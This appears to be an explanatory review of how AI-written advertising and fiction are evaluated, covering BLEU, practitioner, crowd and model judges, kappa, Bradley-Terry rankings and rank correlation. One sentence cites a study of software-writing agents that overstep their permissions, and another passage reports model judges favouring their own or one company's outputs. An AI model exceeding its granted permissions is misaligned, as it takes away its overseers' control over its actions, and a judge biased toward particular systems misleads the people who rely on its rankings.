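# Practitioners, crowds and language models as judges of AI-written creative work

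## How AI-written creative work is judged, and by whom

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write advertisements, campaign ideas, poems and short stories. Creative work can't be checked against a correct answer the way the solution to an equation can, so any claim about its quality rests on someone's judgment. Researchers and companies collect these judgments from practitioners, from lay people recruited in large numbers, and from other language models. These judges often disagree, so the claim that one model writes better copy than another means little unless we know who judged it.

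### One brief, two answers

Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025), in *Creativity Benchmark*, put short advertising briefs to sixteen language models. One brief asks for a "big, campaignable platform idea" for a named brand, meaning an idea from which many separate advertisements can grow. The idea must rest on a strategic or cultural truth, work in any channel and take fewer than 50 words. Suppose the brand sells dog food, and two models reply as follows (both replies are invented):

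- Idea A: "Real owners tell the story of the day their dog saved them."
- Idea B: "Shelter dogs interview the people who want to adopt them, and turn some down."

The easiest way to score them is to measure how much each overlaps with a reference text that somebody already considers good. BLEU, a measure built for machine translation, computes the share of a text's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of those shares, and lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. If the reference is a successful past campaign, also invented, that reads "Real owners tell the story of the day their dog came home," then ten of Idea A's twelve words occur in it. Only "the" matches among Idea B's fourteen words, and because no two-word run matches, its geometric mean is zero. These scores measure only resemblance to an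 old campaign, which a creative director might well hold against Idea A. With a different past success as the reference, Idea B could score higher.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), BLEU scores for open-ended writing are often near zero, even when the writing is good, if only one reference is available. More references help only a little. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had five small language models answer 11,528 open questions from the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in under 50 words each. They compared every answer with all the direct human replies to its question (the median was 14) and kept the best match. On single words, BLEU averaged between 21 and 23 per cent for all five models, against about 17 per cent when the researchers paired questions with answers to other questions. BLEU could therefore help detect off-topic answers, but it could hardly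 rank the models. Falcon3-10B scored highest on single words, and Qwen2.5-7B on runs of up to four. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of what two texts mean, easily separated real from mismatched answers but also gave the five models almost identical scores. This may be partly because the models performed similarly, since three language models acting as judges also found little difference between them.

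*Learning to Create Better Ads* (2020), a study of software that rewrites advertisements, scored each rewrite by its word overlap with a target ad, using the measures BLEU and ROUGE. In one of its two test conditions, the unchanged original ad scored higher than the software's best rewrite.

### What the judges are looking for

By the early 1960s, creativity researchers had converged on a working definition of creativity as the production of novel, appropriate ideas or works, according to *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity* (Amabile and Pillemer, 2012). Bhat and colleagues use the same two criteria for advertising, where an appropriate idea is one that suits the brand and audience and does the job set in the client's brief.

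Creativity requires both originality and usefulness, and neither can replace the other. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, illustrate this with an aeroplane built of cinderblocks, which is original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but unoriginal. Adding the two scores would rate both objects too highly, so they propose a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, an idea that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for usefulness gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, where a plain average would give 0.5. If either score is zero, so is the result. The weights can vary by setting, for instance favouring usefulness in applied research or originality in fine art.

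Somebody still has to supply the numbers for the formula, and the novelty score depends on what that person has seen before. Idea A may move a dog owner who rarely notices advertising, but a copywriter who has sat through years of pet-food pitches will probably recognise it at once. Kim and Runco also allow for an optional component, the maker's intention. They set it at zero for purely machine-made work, which makes the creativity score zero whatever the text is like. That may be a defensible use of the word "creative", but it doesn't help a client choose between Idea A and Idea B, and most comparisons of models are based on the text itself.

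### Three kinds of judge

Here, a practitioner is a judge who does the kind of work being judged for a living or has trained for it, such as a copywriter judging copy. Bhat and colleagues recruited advertising and marketing professionals because crowds often lack the background to judge originality, brand fit and whether an idea will resonate. In *LitBench*, a collection of paired stories for testing automatic judges of fiction, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) call expert judgement reliable but prohibitively expensive for the volume of text that models now produce.

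Crowd raters are people without training in the craft, recruited in large numbers and usually online. The classic case for using them is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* by Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008). They bought 21,690 labels for $25.82 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. In one task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines. On average across the different ratings, four workers together agreed with the experts about as well as a single expert did, though for fear even ten workers did not match one expert. The result transfers only partly to creative work. Snow and colleagues picked tasks that already had expert labels to check against, and a campaign idea has none. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from one rater to the next. If lay raters share a taste that practitioners do not, adding more raters will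 measure that taste more precisely.

A model judge, often called an LLM-as-a-judge, is a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because they found human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and they valued the written reasons a model can give for each verdict. On general chat questions, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. Writing was one of eight categories in their question set, which also covered mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, so the figure is weak evidence about advertising.

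Practitioners were the first judges. Amabile introduced her consensual assessment technique in 1982 because existing pencil-and-paper tests measured differences between people, and she wanted to know how circumstances change the work. Her method counts a product as creative to the extent that expert judges independently agree that it is. Crowdsourcing spread through language research after 2008, and by 2021 crowd ratings had become the usual evidence that a system wrote good stories or poems. That year, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of how the ratings were collected. Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of language models as judges in 2023, and the use of models as judges spread quickly. Fein and colleagues have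 since trained models specifically to judge fiction, using 43,827 pairs of stories.

### What form the verdict takes

The simplest verdict is a score, such as seven out of ten. The judge reads each idea once, and any number of ideas can be scored on the same scale. But one judge may give a seven to an idea that another would give a five, and Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. They also tried giving the judge a reference solution to grade against. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, this cut GPT-4's errors from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. The same method can't be used on a creative task such as a dog-food brief, which has no reference solution.

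A rubric scores qualities such as originality, brand fit and clarity separately, then adds the scores up with weights. It shows where an idea is weak, which a single overall score does not. But as *QUIET* (2026), a test of story writing, points out, someone must decide in advance what quality consists of and assume that the parts simply add together. High marks for originality can then make up for a failure to fit, as with the cinderblock aeroplane. Amabile's technique instead gives its judges no criteria. Jeffries (2012), in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique*, notes that such judges may not know why they find a product creative, and that their agreement is enough. Bhat and colleagues took the same approach with their practitioners, who picked the response they preferred.

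In a pairwise comparison, a judge chooses between two outputs for the same task. The judge doesn't have to apply a rating scale consistently, and the choice resembles the one an agency makes when it compares two creative ideas side by side. But the result doesn't show how good either output is. One idea can beat another when both are bad, and a narrow win counts the same as a decisive one. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of models. Sixteen models make 120 possible pairs for every brief.

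Studies record comparisons with no winner in different ways. Practitioners in *Creativity Benchmark* could declare two responses too similar, or skip the pair if they were unsure. Zheng and colleagues ask a model judge for each verdict twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Such a tie may mean only that the order swayed the model, whereas a practitioner's tie means that the ideas seemed alike. Win rates commonly leave out ties, which hides how often judges had no preference.

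### From choices to a ranking

A pile of pairwise choices needs a further step before it yields a ranking, because not every competitor meets every other equally often. The usual tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor *i* a strength, θi, and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

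Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Two models of equal strength each have a 0.5 chance of winning. *Creativity Benchmark* reports a strength of 0.18 for the highest-rated model and −0.27 for the lowest, a gap of 0.45. Since exp(−0.45) is about 0.64, the top model's chance of beating the bottom one is 1/1.64, or 0.61. A gap of 1 would give a chance of 0.73, and a gap of 2 would give 0.88. Practitioners who express a preference between the best and worst models would therefore be expected to choose the worst about 39 times in 100. Ranking the models from one to sixteen would make the spread look far wider.

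The formula is also used to train automatic judges. Fein and colleagues apply it to the difference between a model's scores for the two stories in each pair, and adjust the model until it tends to score the preferred one higher.

Giving each competitor a single strength is a strong simplification in matters of taste. If fifty art directors always choose Idea A and fifty always choose Idea B, the two ideas get equal fitted strengths, just as they would if all hundred directors had tossed a coin. A client would want to know which had happened, and would need the individual votes to find out.

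### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Which idea is better?" can mean at least three things: which one practitioners prefer, which one the audience prefers, or which one sells. The evidence for each comes from a different source.

Practitioners judge by making a choice like the one they make at work. Bhat and colleagues asked theirs to select the response they would choose in a real review. To measure audience preferences, Fein and colleagues used votes that readers had already cast on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt. They paired stories written for the same prompt and discarded pairs with similar vote counts. The story with more votes also had to be the later of the two, so that its lead could not come from having been posted longer. They still call upvotes an imperfect proxy for creative quality, since votes can also reflect the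 habits of a community. Paid crowd raters may not belong to the intended audience at all. A worker who has never owned a dog, for example, can give a lay judgment of Idea A but is hardly part of its audience.

Advertising copy can be tested without judges by running it in a live campaign. *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019), a study of machine-written health advertisements, ran twenty ads on Microsoft's advertising platform for eight weeks and counted clicks. Ads that the software generated from scratch drew about 28 per cent fewer clicks than those written by people. When the software instead rephrased the human-written ads, clicks rose by 32 per cent. The sample was small, both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and people who click on an ad may not buy anything. But the test measured how people responded when they came across the ads, which a panel's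 preferences cannot show.

A language model has no professional stake in an ad and won't buy the product, so its verdict is at best a prediction of someone else's. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared eleven models with human judges across twenty language datasets. On graded ratings, every model tracked non-experts more closely than experts. They advise checking a model's verdicts against human ones on the particular task before relying on it. For advertising, that means first deciding whether the human verdicts should come from the agency or from the people who will see the ad.

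## What it means for two judges to agree

Before relying on a model judge, researchers usually compare its verdicts with those of people and report the result as raw agreement, kappa or a rank correlation. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the claim that a model "agrees with humans" is incomplete without the measure used.

### Agreement on single items

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. If a copywriter and a model each pick the better of two ideas for 100 briefs and pick the same one 70 times, their raw agreement is 70 per cent. Some of those matches are luck, since two people tossing coins would match on about 50 briefs.

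Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the luck out:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each verdict. Multiplying the two judges' shares for each verdict and adding up the products gives Pe. If the copywriter and the model each choose the first idea half the time, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With Po at 0.7, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

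Two judges agree more often by chance when both give the same verdict most of the time. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well language models follow complicated instructions, three model judges decided whether each answer met each requirement. Any two of them agreed on 94 to 96 per cent of items. But each judge passed about 90 per cent of the items, so chance alone would have produced about 85 per cent agreement, and the kappas were only 0.53 to 0.64.

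### A checker for search ads

The same problem is more severe in an example from Amazon. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoEval-Main, an automatic checker meant to reduce human review of machine-written search ads. Fixed rules first remove ads that break basic requirements, such as the ban on mentioning sales or discounts. A language model then scores the rest from 0 to 5 on relevance to the search keyword and on whether they are general enough, and the system accepts ads that reach a threshold on both. On 150,000 ad texts that human reviewers had already accepted or rejected, the checker agreed with the reviewers 89.57 per cent of the time.

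The reviewers had accepted 97.21 per cent of the ads, so a program that accepted every ad would have agreed with them more often than AutoEval-Main did.

Liu and colleagues also report the two kinds of disagreement as shares of all ads. The checker rejected 8.90 per cent that the reviewers had accepted, and accepted 1.53 per cent that they had rejected. The full table, shown here per 10,000 ads, follows from these figures and the reviewers' acceptance rate. The paper does not include the table or the calculations based on it.

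| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 8,831 | 890 | 9,721 |
| Reviewers reject | 153 | 126 | 279 |
| Total | 8,984 | 1,016 | 10,000 |

The checker caught 126 of the 279 ads that the reviewers rejected, or about 45 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.9721 × 0.8984 + 0.0279 × 0.1016, or about 0.876, so kappa is (0.8957 − 0.876) / (1 − 0.876), or about 0.16. The program that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. Liu and colleagues call their result "substantial alignment", but a kappa of 0.16 counts as "slight" on the scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, which many papers still use.

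The checker may still be useful. The reviewers had rejected 1.7 per cent of the ads it let through, compared with 2.79 per cent of the whole set. For every hundred ads, it also rejected about nine acceptable ones, which a company that can generate replacements cheaply might tolerate. Stricter thresholds steeply increased the number of acceptable ads rejected. With the strictest combination the paper reports, the checker would have caught about 65 per cent of the reviewers' rejections, but it would also have rejected 35.27 per cent of all ads against the reviewers' verdict, and kappa would have fallen to about 0.04.

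Some of the checker's apparent mistakes may actually be the reviewers' mistakes. When Liu and colleagues audited a sample of the human verdicts, they judged 29 per cent of the rejections and 3 per cent of the acceptances to be wrong. Acceptances are so common that 3 per cent of them is about 292 ads in 10,000, which is more than the reviewers rejected in total. If the audit is right, the reviewers caught only about 40 per cent of the ads that deserved rejection.

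The reviewers used guidelines drawn up with marketers to decide whether an ad was acceptable to run, so their decisions don't measure creative merit. Nearly half of the rejections were for ads that did not fit the keyword. The guidelines also list "too creative" as a reason to reject an ad, meaning one so abstract or imaginative that it strays from a clear message. A judge could agree with these reviewers on every ad and still be unable to predict which of two acceptable ads a creative director would choose.

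### What kappa hides

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it also depends on how common each verdict is. Suppose AutoEval-Main still accepted 91 per cent of the ads that reviewers accept and rejected 45 per cent of those they reject, but the reviewers had rejected half of the ads. Raw agreement would fall to 68 per cent and kappa would rise to 0.36. Comparing kappas from two studies is therefore risky when a verdict is much rarer in one study than in the other.

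Kappa can fall to zero or below when one verdict is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of software-writing agents that overstep their permissions, found kappas slightly below zero between a model judge and human annotators on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, because the judge and the annotators disagreed on a few of the rare cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for this reason and reports alternatives, including a "prevalence-adjusted" kappa. With two possible verdicts, however, that measure is twice the raw agreement minus one. It would give AutoEval-Main 0.79 and the program that accepts everything 0.94, so it has the same problem as raw agreement.

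*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the judge's success rates on the two classes. AutoEval-Main gets 68 per cent on this measure, and a judge that accepts everything would get 50. The method treats one set of verdicts as the truth, which is reasonable when checking for a banned word but much less so when judging a campaign idea. For creative work, the safest course is to publish the whole table so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

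This is less of a problem for pairwise comparisons, because a study can shuffle the order of the two outputs so that each position wins about half the time. But if practitioners must choose and the model is allowed to call a tie, every tie counts as a disagreement and lowers kappa, even where the practitioners would have struggled to choose.

### Agreement on a ranking

Someone choosing a model to write copy may not care about single verdicts as long as the final ranking is right. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. There are two common versions. Kendall's tau takes every possible pair of competitors, subtracts the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently from the share they order alike, and so has a direct meaning. Spearman's rho works from the distance between each competitor's two positions, and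 penalises one large displacement more than several small ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a competitor's two positions and n is the number of competitors, with no ties. Suppose practitioners rank four models A, B, C, D and a model judge ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Two models each move one place, so rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Because the same swap gives different values of tau and rho, a rho from one paper shouldn't be compared directly with a tau from another.

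Correlation is also unaffected by the level of the scores. A judge who marks every idea two points lower than a copywriter does correlates perfectly with her but never gives the same mark. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges in two steps. Thirty-six correlated with human scores at 0.80 or better, but only 27 of those passed a test based on kappa.

### When verdicts and rankings part company

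A ranking can be good even when agreement on single items is poor, because mistakes that fall evenly on all competitors tend to cancel out. In *Creativity Benchmark*, the strongest model has a 61 per cent chance of beating the weakest when practitioners judge. A judge that reversed a random 30 per cent of the practitioners' verdicts would prefer the stronger model 0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.3 = 54.4 per cent of the time. The model's lead over an even split would shrink from 11 points to 4.4, but the order would still be right. The judge would need about six times as many comparisons to establish that order with the same confidence.

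This is why *Judging the Judges* (2024) concluded that a judge can tell which model is better without agreeing closely with people. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found that this holds if answers are simply good or bad and the judge behaves the same way towards every model it scores. With three or more grades of quality, that consistency no longer guarantees that the true ranking can be recovered.

A judge can agree with practitioners on most comparisons and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose practitioners prefer model A to model B in 52 of 100 comparisons, and a judge agrees with them on 94. If all six disagreements turn a win for A into a win for B, the judge puts B ahead by 54 to 46, even though raw agreement is 94 per cent and kappa is 0.88. Margins this narrow are normal in creative work. Neighbouring models in *Creativity Benchmark* are on average only 0.03 apart in strength,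 so the better one wins fewer than 51 comparisons in 100. A judge that shifted one or two verdicts in 100 towards the weaker model could reverse their order.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests on single items miss this kind of bias for or against particular systems. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) identifies a model's preference for its own output as one source of the bias. The effect can be large. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, found that model judges completely reversed the order of two kinds of system, ranking every system built on a language model above all the others.

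*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) measured verdicts and rankings on the same material. Five model judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better response. The votes ranked nine systems, which form 36 pairs.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking | Pairs out of order |
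|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

(The last column is calculated from tau.) Two judges with kappas of 0.3 or less came close to the voters' ranking. But Han and Kim had predicted before the study that the median tau would exceed 0.8, and it was 0.67, so we can't assume that a judge with a low kappa will still get the ranking right. The kappas also look worse than they might have, because Han and Kim excluded comparisons in which the voter declared a tie, while the judges declared ties in 12 to 22 per cent of comparisons.

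Luna's results show how errors that favour some systems over others damage a ranking. Luna scored Anthropic's systems far more favourably than the voters did, by 0.245 on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The voters' three lowest-ranked systems were all Anthropic's, so this bias alone would raise the systems at the bottom of the ranking. More comparisons would not have fixed the problem. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, using only 25 comparisons each, while Luna failed on 16 of those pairs even with 100. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may partly explain the result.

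### The ceiling

Practitioners disagree with one another about creative work, so no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose that for every pair of ads, 70 per cent of copywriters would prefer one and 30 per cent the other. Two copywriters drawn at random would then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. The best possible judge would always pick the ad that most copywriters prefer, and would agree with a randomly drawn copywriter 70 per cent of the time. A judge can therefore agree with practitioners somewhat more often than they agree with each other, but in this example no judge could reach 90 per cent.

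A judge can look much better when compared with a majority verdict. If five of these copywriters vote on each pair, the majority picks the generally preferred ad about 84 per cent of the time, so the ideal judge agrees with the majority that often. A sixth copywriter would agree with it only about 64 per cent of the time, because the vote averages out individual quirks that still affect her own verdict.

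A real study got results very close to this invented case. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people with advanced degrees and relevant expertise to compare AI-written research reports, with five people judging each of ten pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 58 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the uncertainty range for the 68 per cent figure is 54 to 80 per cent, so the study does not establish that the model predicted experts' choices better than a typical expert would. But 68 per cent agreement can be a good result when experts agree with each other only 58 per cent of the time.

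For fiction, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) compared a model judge with human annotators on 100 samples. The humans agreed with each other on 91.6 per cent of the labels, and the judge agreed with them on 89.9 per cent. The judge's agreement was lower than the humans' on basic requirements, such as whether the story was complete and followed the prompt (93.2 per cent against 96.7), and marginally higher on genre, tone and style (85.4 against 84.8). Solati Dehkordi and Lampos point out that they compared the judge with the annotators' pooled verdict, which favours it on the more subjective labels. Recognising that a story is sombre or unfinished is also a very different task from deciding whether it is good.

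The fairest comparison measures the judge's agreement with individual humans in the same way as their agreement with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, did this with six annotators. Pairs of humans agreed on 88.9 per cent of verdicts (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with individual humans on 86.7 per cent (kappa 0.71). The small gap suggests that the judge could serve as one more annotator on that task, where a written rubric defined each violation. Another judge, GPT-5.4, had a kappa of 0.60.

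*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that replacing individual human labels with their majority raised agreement with models by 0.08 on average, even though the models' labels stayed the same. Agreement was measured on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. The paper adds that a majority can overrule a defensible minority reading. In advertising, that minority might include the one creative director who sees the potential in an odd idea.

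A model can agree with pooled human ratings more closely than a single person does, even though human agreement is sometimes called an "upper bound". Bavaresco and colleagues estimated this bound for many of their datasets by comparing one rater at a time with the pooled ratings. Most models scored well below it, but on machine-written recipes GPT-4o's rank correlation with the pooled ratings was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for a single person. On one set of yes-or-no questions about conversations, a single rater reached a kappa of 0.58 with the pooled verdicts and GPT-4o only 0.05, so disagreement among the raters can't explain GPT-4o's low score.

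### What noise does to a rank correlation

Rankings have a ceiling as well. If researchers repeated a practitioner study with new practitioners and new briefs, some models would change places. The reliability of a ranking is the correlation to be expected between two such runs. Noise in either ranking pulls their correlation towards zero, an effect known as attenuation, which Charles Spearman described in 1904:

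observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of first ranking × reliability of second)

Suppose a practitioner ranking has a reliability of 0.5 and a model judge's ranking has one of 0.8. Even if the judge had exactly the practitioners' taste, the expected correlation between the two rankings would be only √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.9, the expected correlation would be about 0.57. The formula was made for scores and is approximate for ranks, and with a handful of models any single result can be far from the expected value.

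*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) offers a check on the formula with real scores from 80 trained raters, who judged the speech of language learners. For fluency, one rater's scores had a reliability of 0.371, and the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979. The formula predicts a correlation of √(0.371 × 0.979), or 0.60, between a single rater and the average, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

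Adding raters raises reliability, but each new rater adds less than the last. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), provided their errors are independent. Seven of those fluency raters would reach about 0.8, and the next 73 would add less than 0.2. Reliability also depends on how much the competitors differ in quality. A panel that reliably ranks a very strong model above a very weak one will do little better than chance at ranking sixteen models of nearly equal strength.

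A model judge's reliability is easy to overstate. In Han and Kim's study, Flash-Lite gave the same verdict whenever it judged a comparison again, but repeating a verdict on the same two responses doesn't show whether new requests would yield the same ranking. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that a judge can repeat itself almost perfectly while strongly favouring whichever response appears in a particular position.

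Blaming a low correlation on attenuation, the weakening effect of noise in the ratings, is legitimate only when someone has measured that noise. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the average of nine human raters had a reliability of 0.996, so noise in the human ratings explains almost none of the model judges' disagreement with them. For advertising, Bhat and colleagues report rank correlations between model judges and practitioner panels that are typically 0.35 or lower. Noise alone would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.35 only if the reliabilities of the two rankings multiplied to about 0.12, for instance if each were 0.35.

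## Practitioners as judges, and whether their choices predict sales

Testing a model judge against practitioners assumes that practitioners' judgments are worth matching. Practitioners know things about the job that outsiders don't, and creativity researchers have long treated agreement among experts as the best evidence of creative quality. Clients usually hope that the ads professionals prefer will also sell more, but the evidence for that is poor.

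### What a practitioner knows

In the invented dog-food example from earlier, Idea A is about owners whose dogs saved them, and Idea B is about shelter dogs that interview would-be adopters. A copywriter who has worked on pet food knows how many rival brands have run stories like Idea A, and so how little it would set this brand apart. Whether an idea is a cliché depends on the product category, so a talking shelter dog may be stale in pet food but fresh in an ad for a bank.

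The brand's history matters too. If it ran a shelter campaign three years ago, Idea B could be a welcome sequel or a tired repeat. If it has spent a decade presenting itself as the vet's choice, comic dogs may weaken that image. A short brief leaves out this history, so a practitioner who has never worked on the brand is also partly guessing.

Regulation and the ad's channel also limit which ideas can be used, regardless of taste. Idea A promises "real owners", and the US Federal Trade Commission expects an ad that presents people as actual customers to use actual customers or disclose that it hasn't. A line suggesting that the food cures a disease could lead regulators to treat the product as a drug. In Idea B the dogs speak, which is easy on video and very hard in a search ad with room for a few words.

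The hardest thing to judge is whether an idea can become a campaign. Idea B would allow a new ad for each new dog and each nervous applicant, perhaps for years. Idea A also offers plenty of stories, but they may all feel the same after the third rescue. The practitioners in *Creativity Benchmark* judged ideas like these from fewer than 50 words, so they had to imagine ads that nobody had made.

A client could give a crowd rater or a model some of this knowledge in writing, such as the legal rules and the list of past campaigns, but a sense of what has become stale is harder to put into a prompt.

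### Amabile's technique, step by step

The consensual assessment technique turns expert opinion into a measurement. In outline, Amabile's procedure runs as follows:

1. The researcher sets everyone the same open-ended task, which must end in something judges can examine, such as a collage, a poem or a headline. It shouldn't depend heavily on a skill that only some participants have.
2. The researcher recruits judges who know the field. They needn't all be equally distinguished.
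3. Each judge works alone, with no training, no discussion and no definition of creativity.
4. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them against one another, not against the best work ever done in the field.
5. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and appeal, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" has simply come to mean "well made".
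6. The researcher measures how far the judges agree and, if they agree well enough, averages their ratings.

The technique depends on its last step. Jeffries describes the appropriate judges as people familiar with the field, and the technique assumes that they will independently recognise the same work as creative. The judges have to work alone because agreement after a discussion might show only that the most forceful judge had persuaded the others.

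The agreement can sound stronger than it is, because researchers often report the reliability of the panel's average rather than that of a single judge. By the formula for averaging raters given earlier, ten judges whose average has a reliability of 0.8 may each have a reliability of only about 0.29. Two such panels would rank the work similarly, even though two individual judges would often disagree. The lower figure applies to a client who consults one creative director.

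Judges may also agree for reasons other than quality. Ten copywriters who trained at the same few agencies may have picked up the same fashions, and agreement alone can't show whether judges share a fashion or have good judgement. The scores also don't carry over from one study to another. Judges rate the products in a study against each other, so the best of twenty dull ideas can get a high score. Researchers still often call the technique a "gold standard", a reputation that Cseh and Jeffries critically review in *A scattered CAT*.

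### Who counts as an expert

Amabile's definition doesn't specify how familiar a judge must be with the field. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had experts and novices rate short fiction by students. The two groups' average ratings differed only slightly, but their ratings of the stories correlated at 0.71, so one set accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Kaufman and colleagues advise caution in using non-experts.

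Creativity researchers use the term quasi-experts for people between the two groups, who have some training or experience but no recognised standing. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, reviewed the research and suggested them as a compromise between rigour and cost. Quasi-experts seem to be adequate judges of short stories, but results for engineering designs are mixed. Advertising could resemble either, since a headline is a piece of writing that also has to serve a practical purpose.

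A graduate student of copywriting is a typical quasi-expert. She has read widely and can recognise a borrowed idea, but she may never have seen a client reject an idea or a campaign run out of material in its second year. Her opinion is probably useful on a headline's style, but less useful on whether a campaign idea could last five years.

Award jurors have the standing that Amabile's technique requires of judges, and they have seen a great deal of recent work. Their opinions are useful evidence of whether an idea is original. But awards reflect what the profession admires, so other evidence is needed to predict whether an idea will increase sales.

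Performance marketers run ads whose clicks or purchases the company can count, so they often learn within days which of two versions did better. Jurors and students rarely get such feedback. But the feedback covers only the kinds of ad a marketer has already run, and someone who is excellent at choosing search headlines may never have had to judge a campaign idea. A panel described only as "marketing professionals" could include performance marketers, jurors and students, whose verdicts would mean different things.

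### Fourteen questions about a short story

*Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023) built on Amabile's technique but first had experts write criteria for the judges. Its Torrance Test of Creative Writing scores finished stories under four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration). The headings come from an older test by the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance, which measures how people come up with ideas. Eight writers, teachers and students of writing proposed 126 measures under these headings. The researchers sorted the measures into 14 groups, with one yes-or-no question for each.

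Judges answer separate questions about each story, including whether the ending feels "natural and earned", whether the story avoids clichés, whether its turns are both surprising and appropriate, and whether it has a subtext. They give a written reason for every answer, and a story's score is the number of tests it passes.

To try out the tests, the researchers chose twelve stories from *The New Yorker* and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of each plot. Ten new experts, made up of university teachers, literary agents and writers with master's degrees, judged the 48 stories without knowing who had written them. Three experts read each story, which produced 2,016 verdicts. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7 per cent of the tests on average, Claude's 30.0 per cent, GPT-4's 27.9 per cent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 per cent.

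The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, averaged 0.41. It ranged from 0.27, for the balance between scene and summary and for whether the story held together, to 0.66, for subtext and for originality of theme. Their total scores agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.69. Chakrabarty and colleagues therefore recommend that one expert apply all 14 tests to a story.

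Some of that 0.69 correlation probably comes from the large difference between the *New Yorker* stories and the rest. Experts who could only tell the two groups apart would still produce correlated totals.

The same three models then answered the 14 questions for all 48 stories in place of the experts, with prompts that told them to list the relevant evidence before deciding. Their average kappas against the majority verdict of the three experts were 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude. All three models are long out of date, so these 2023 figures are weak evidence about current model judges.

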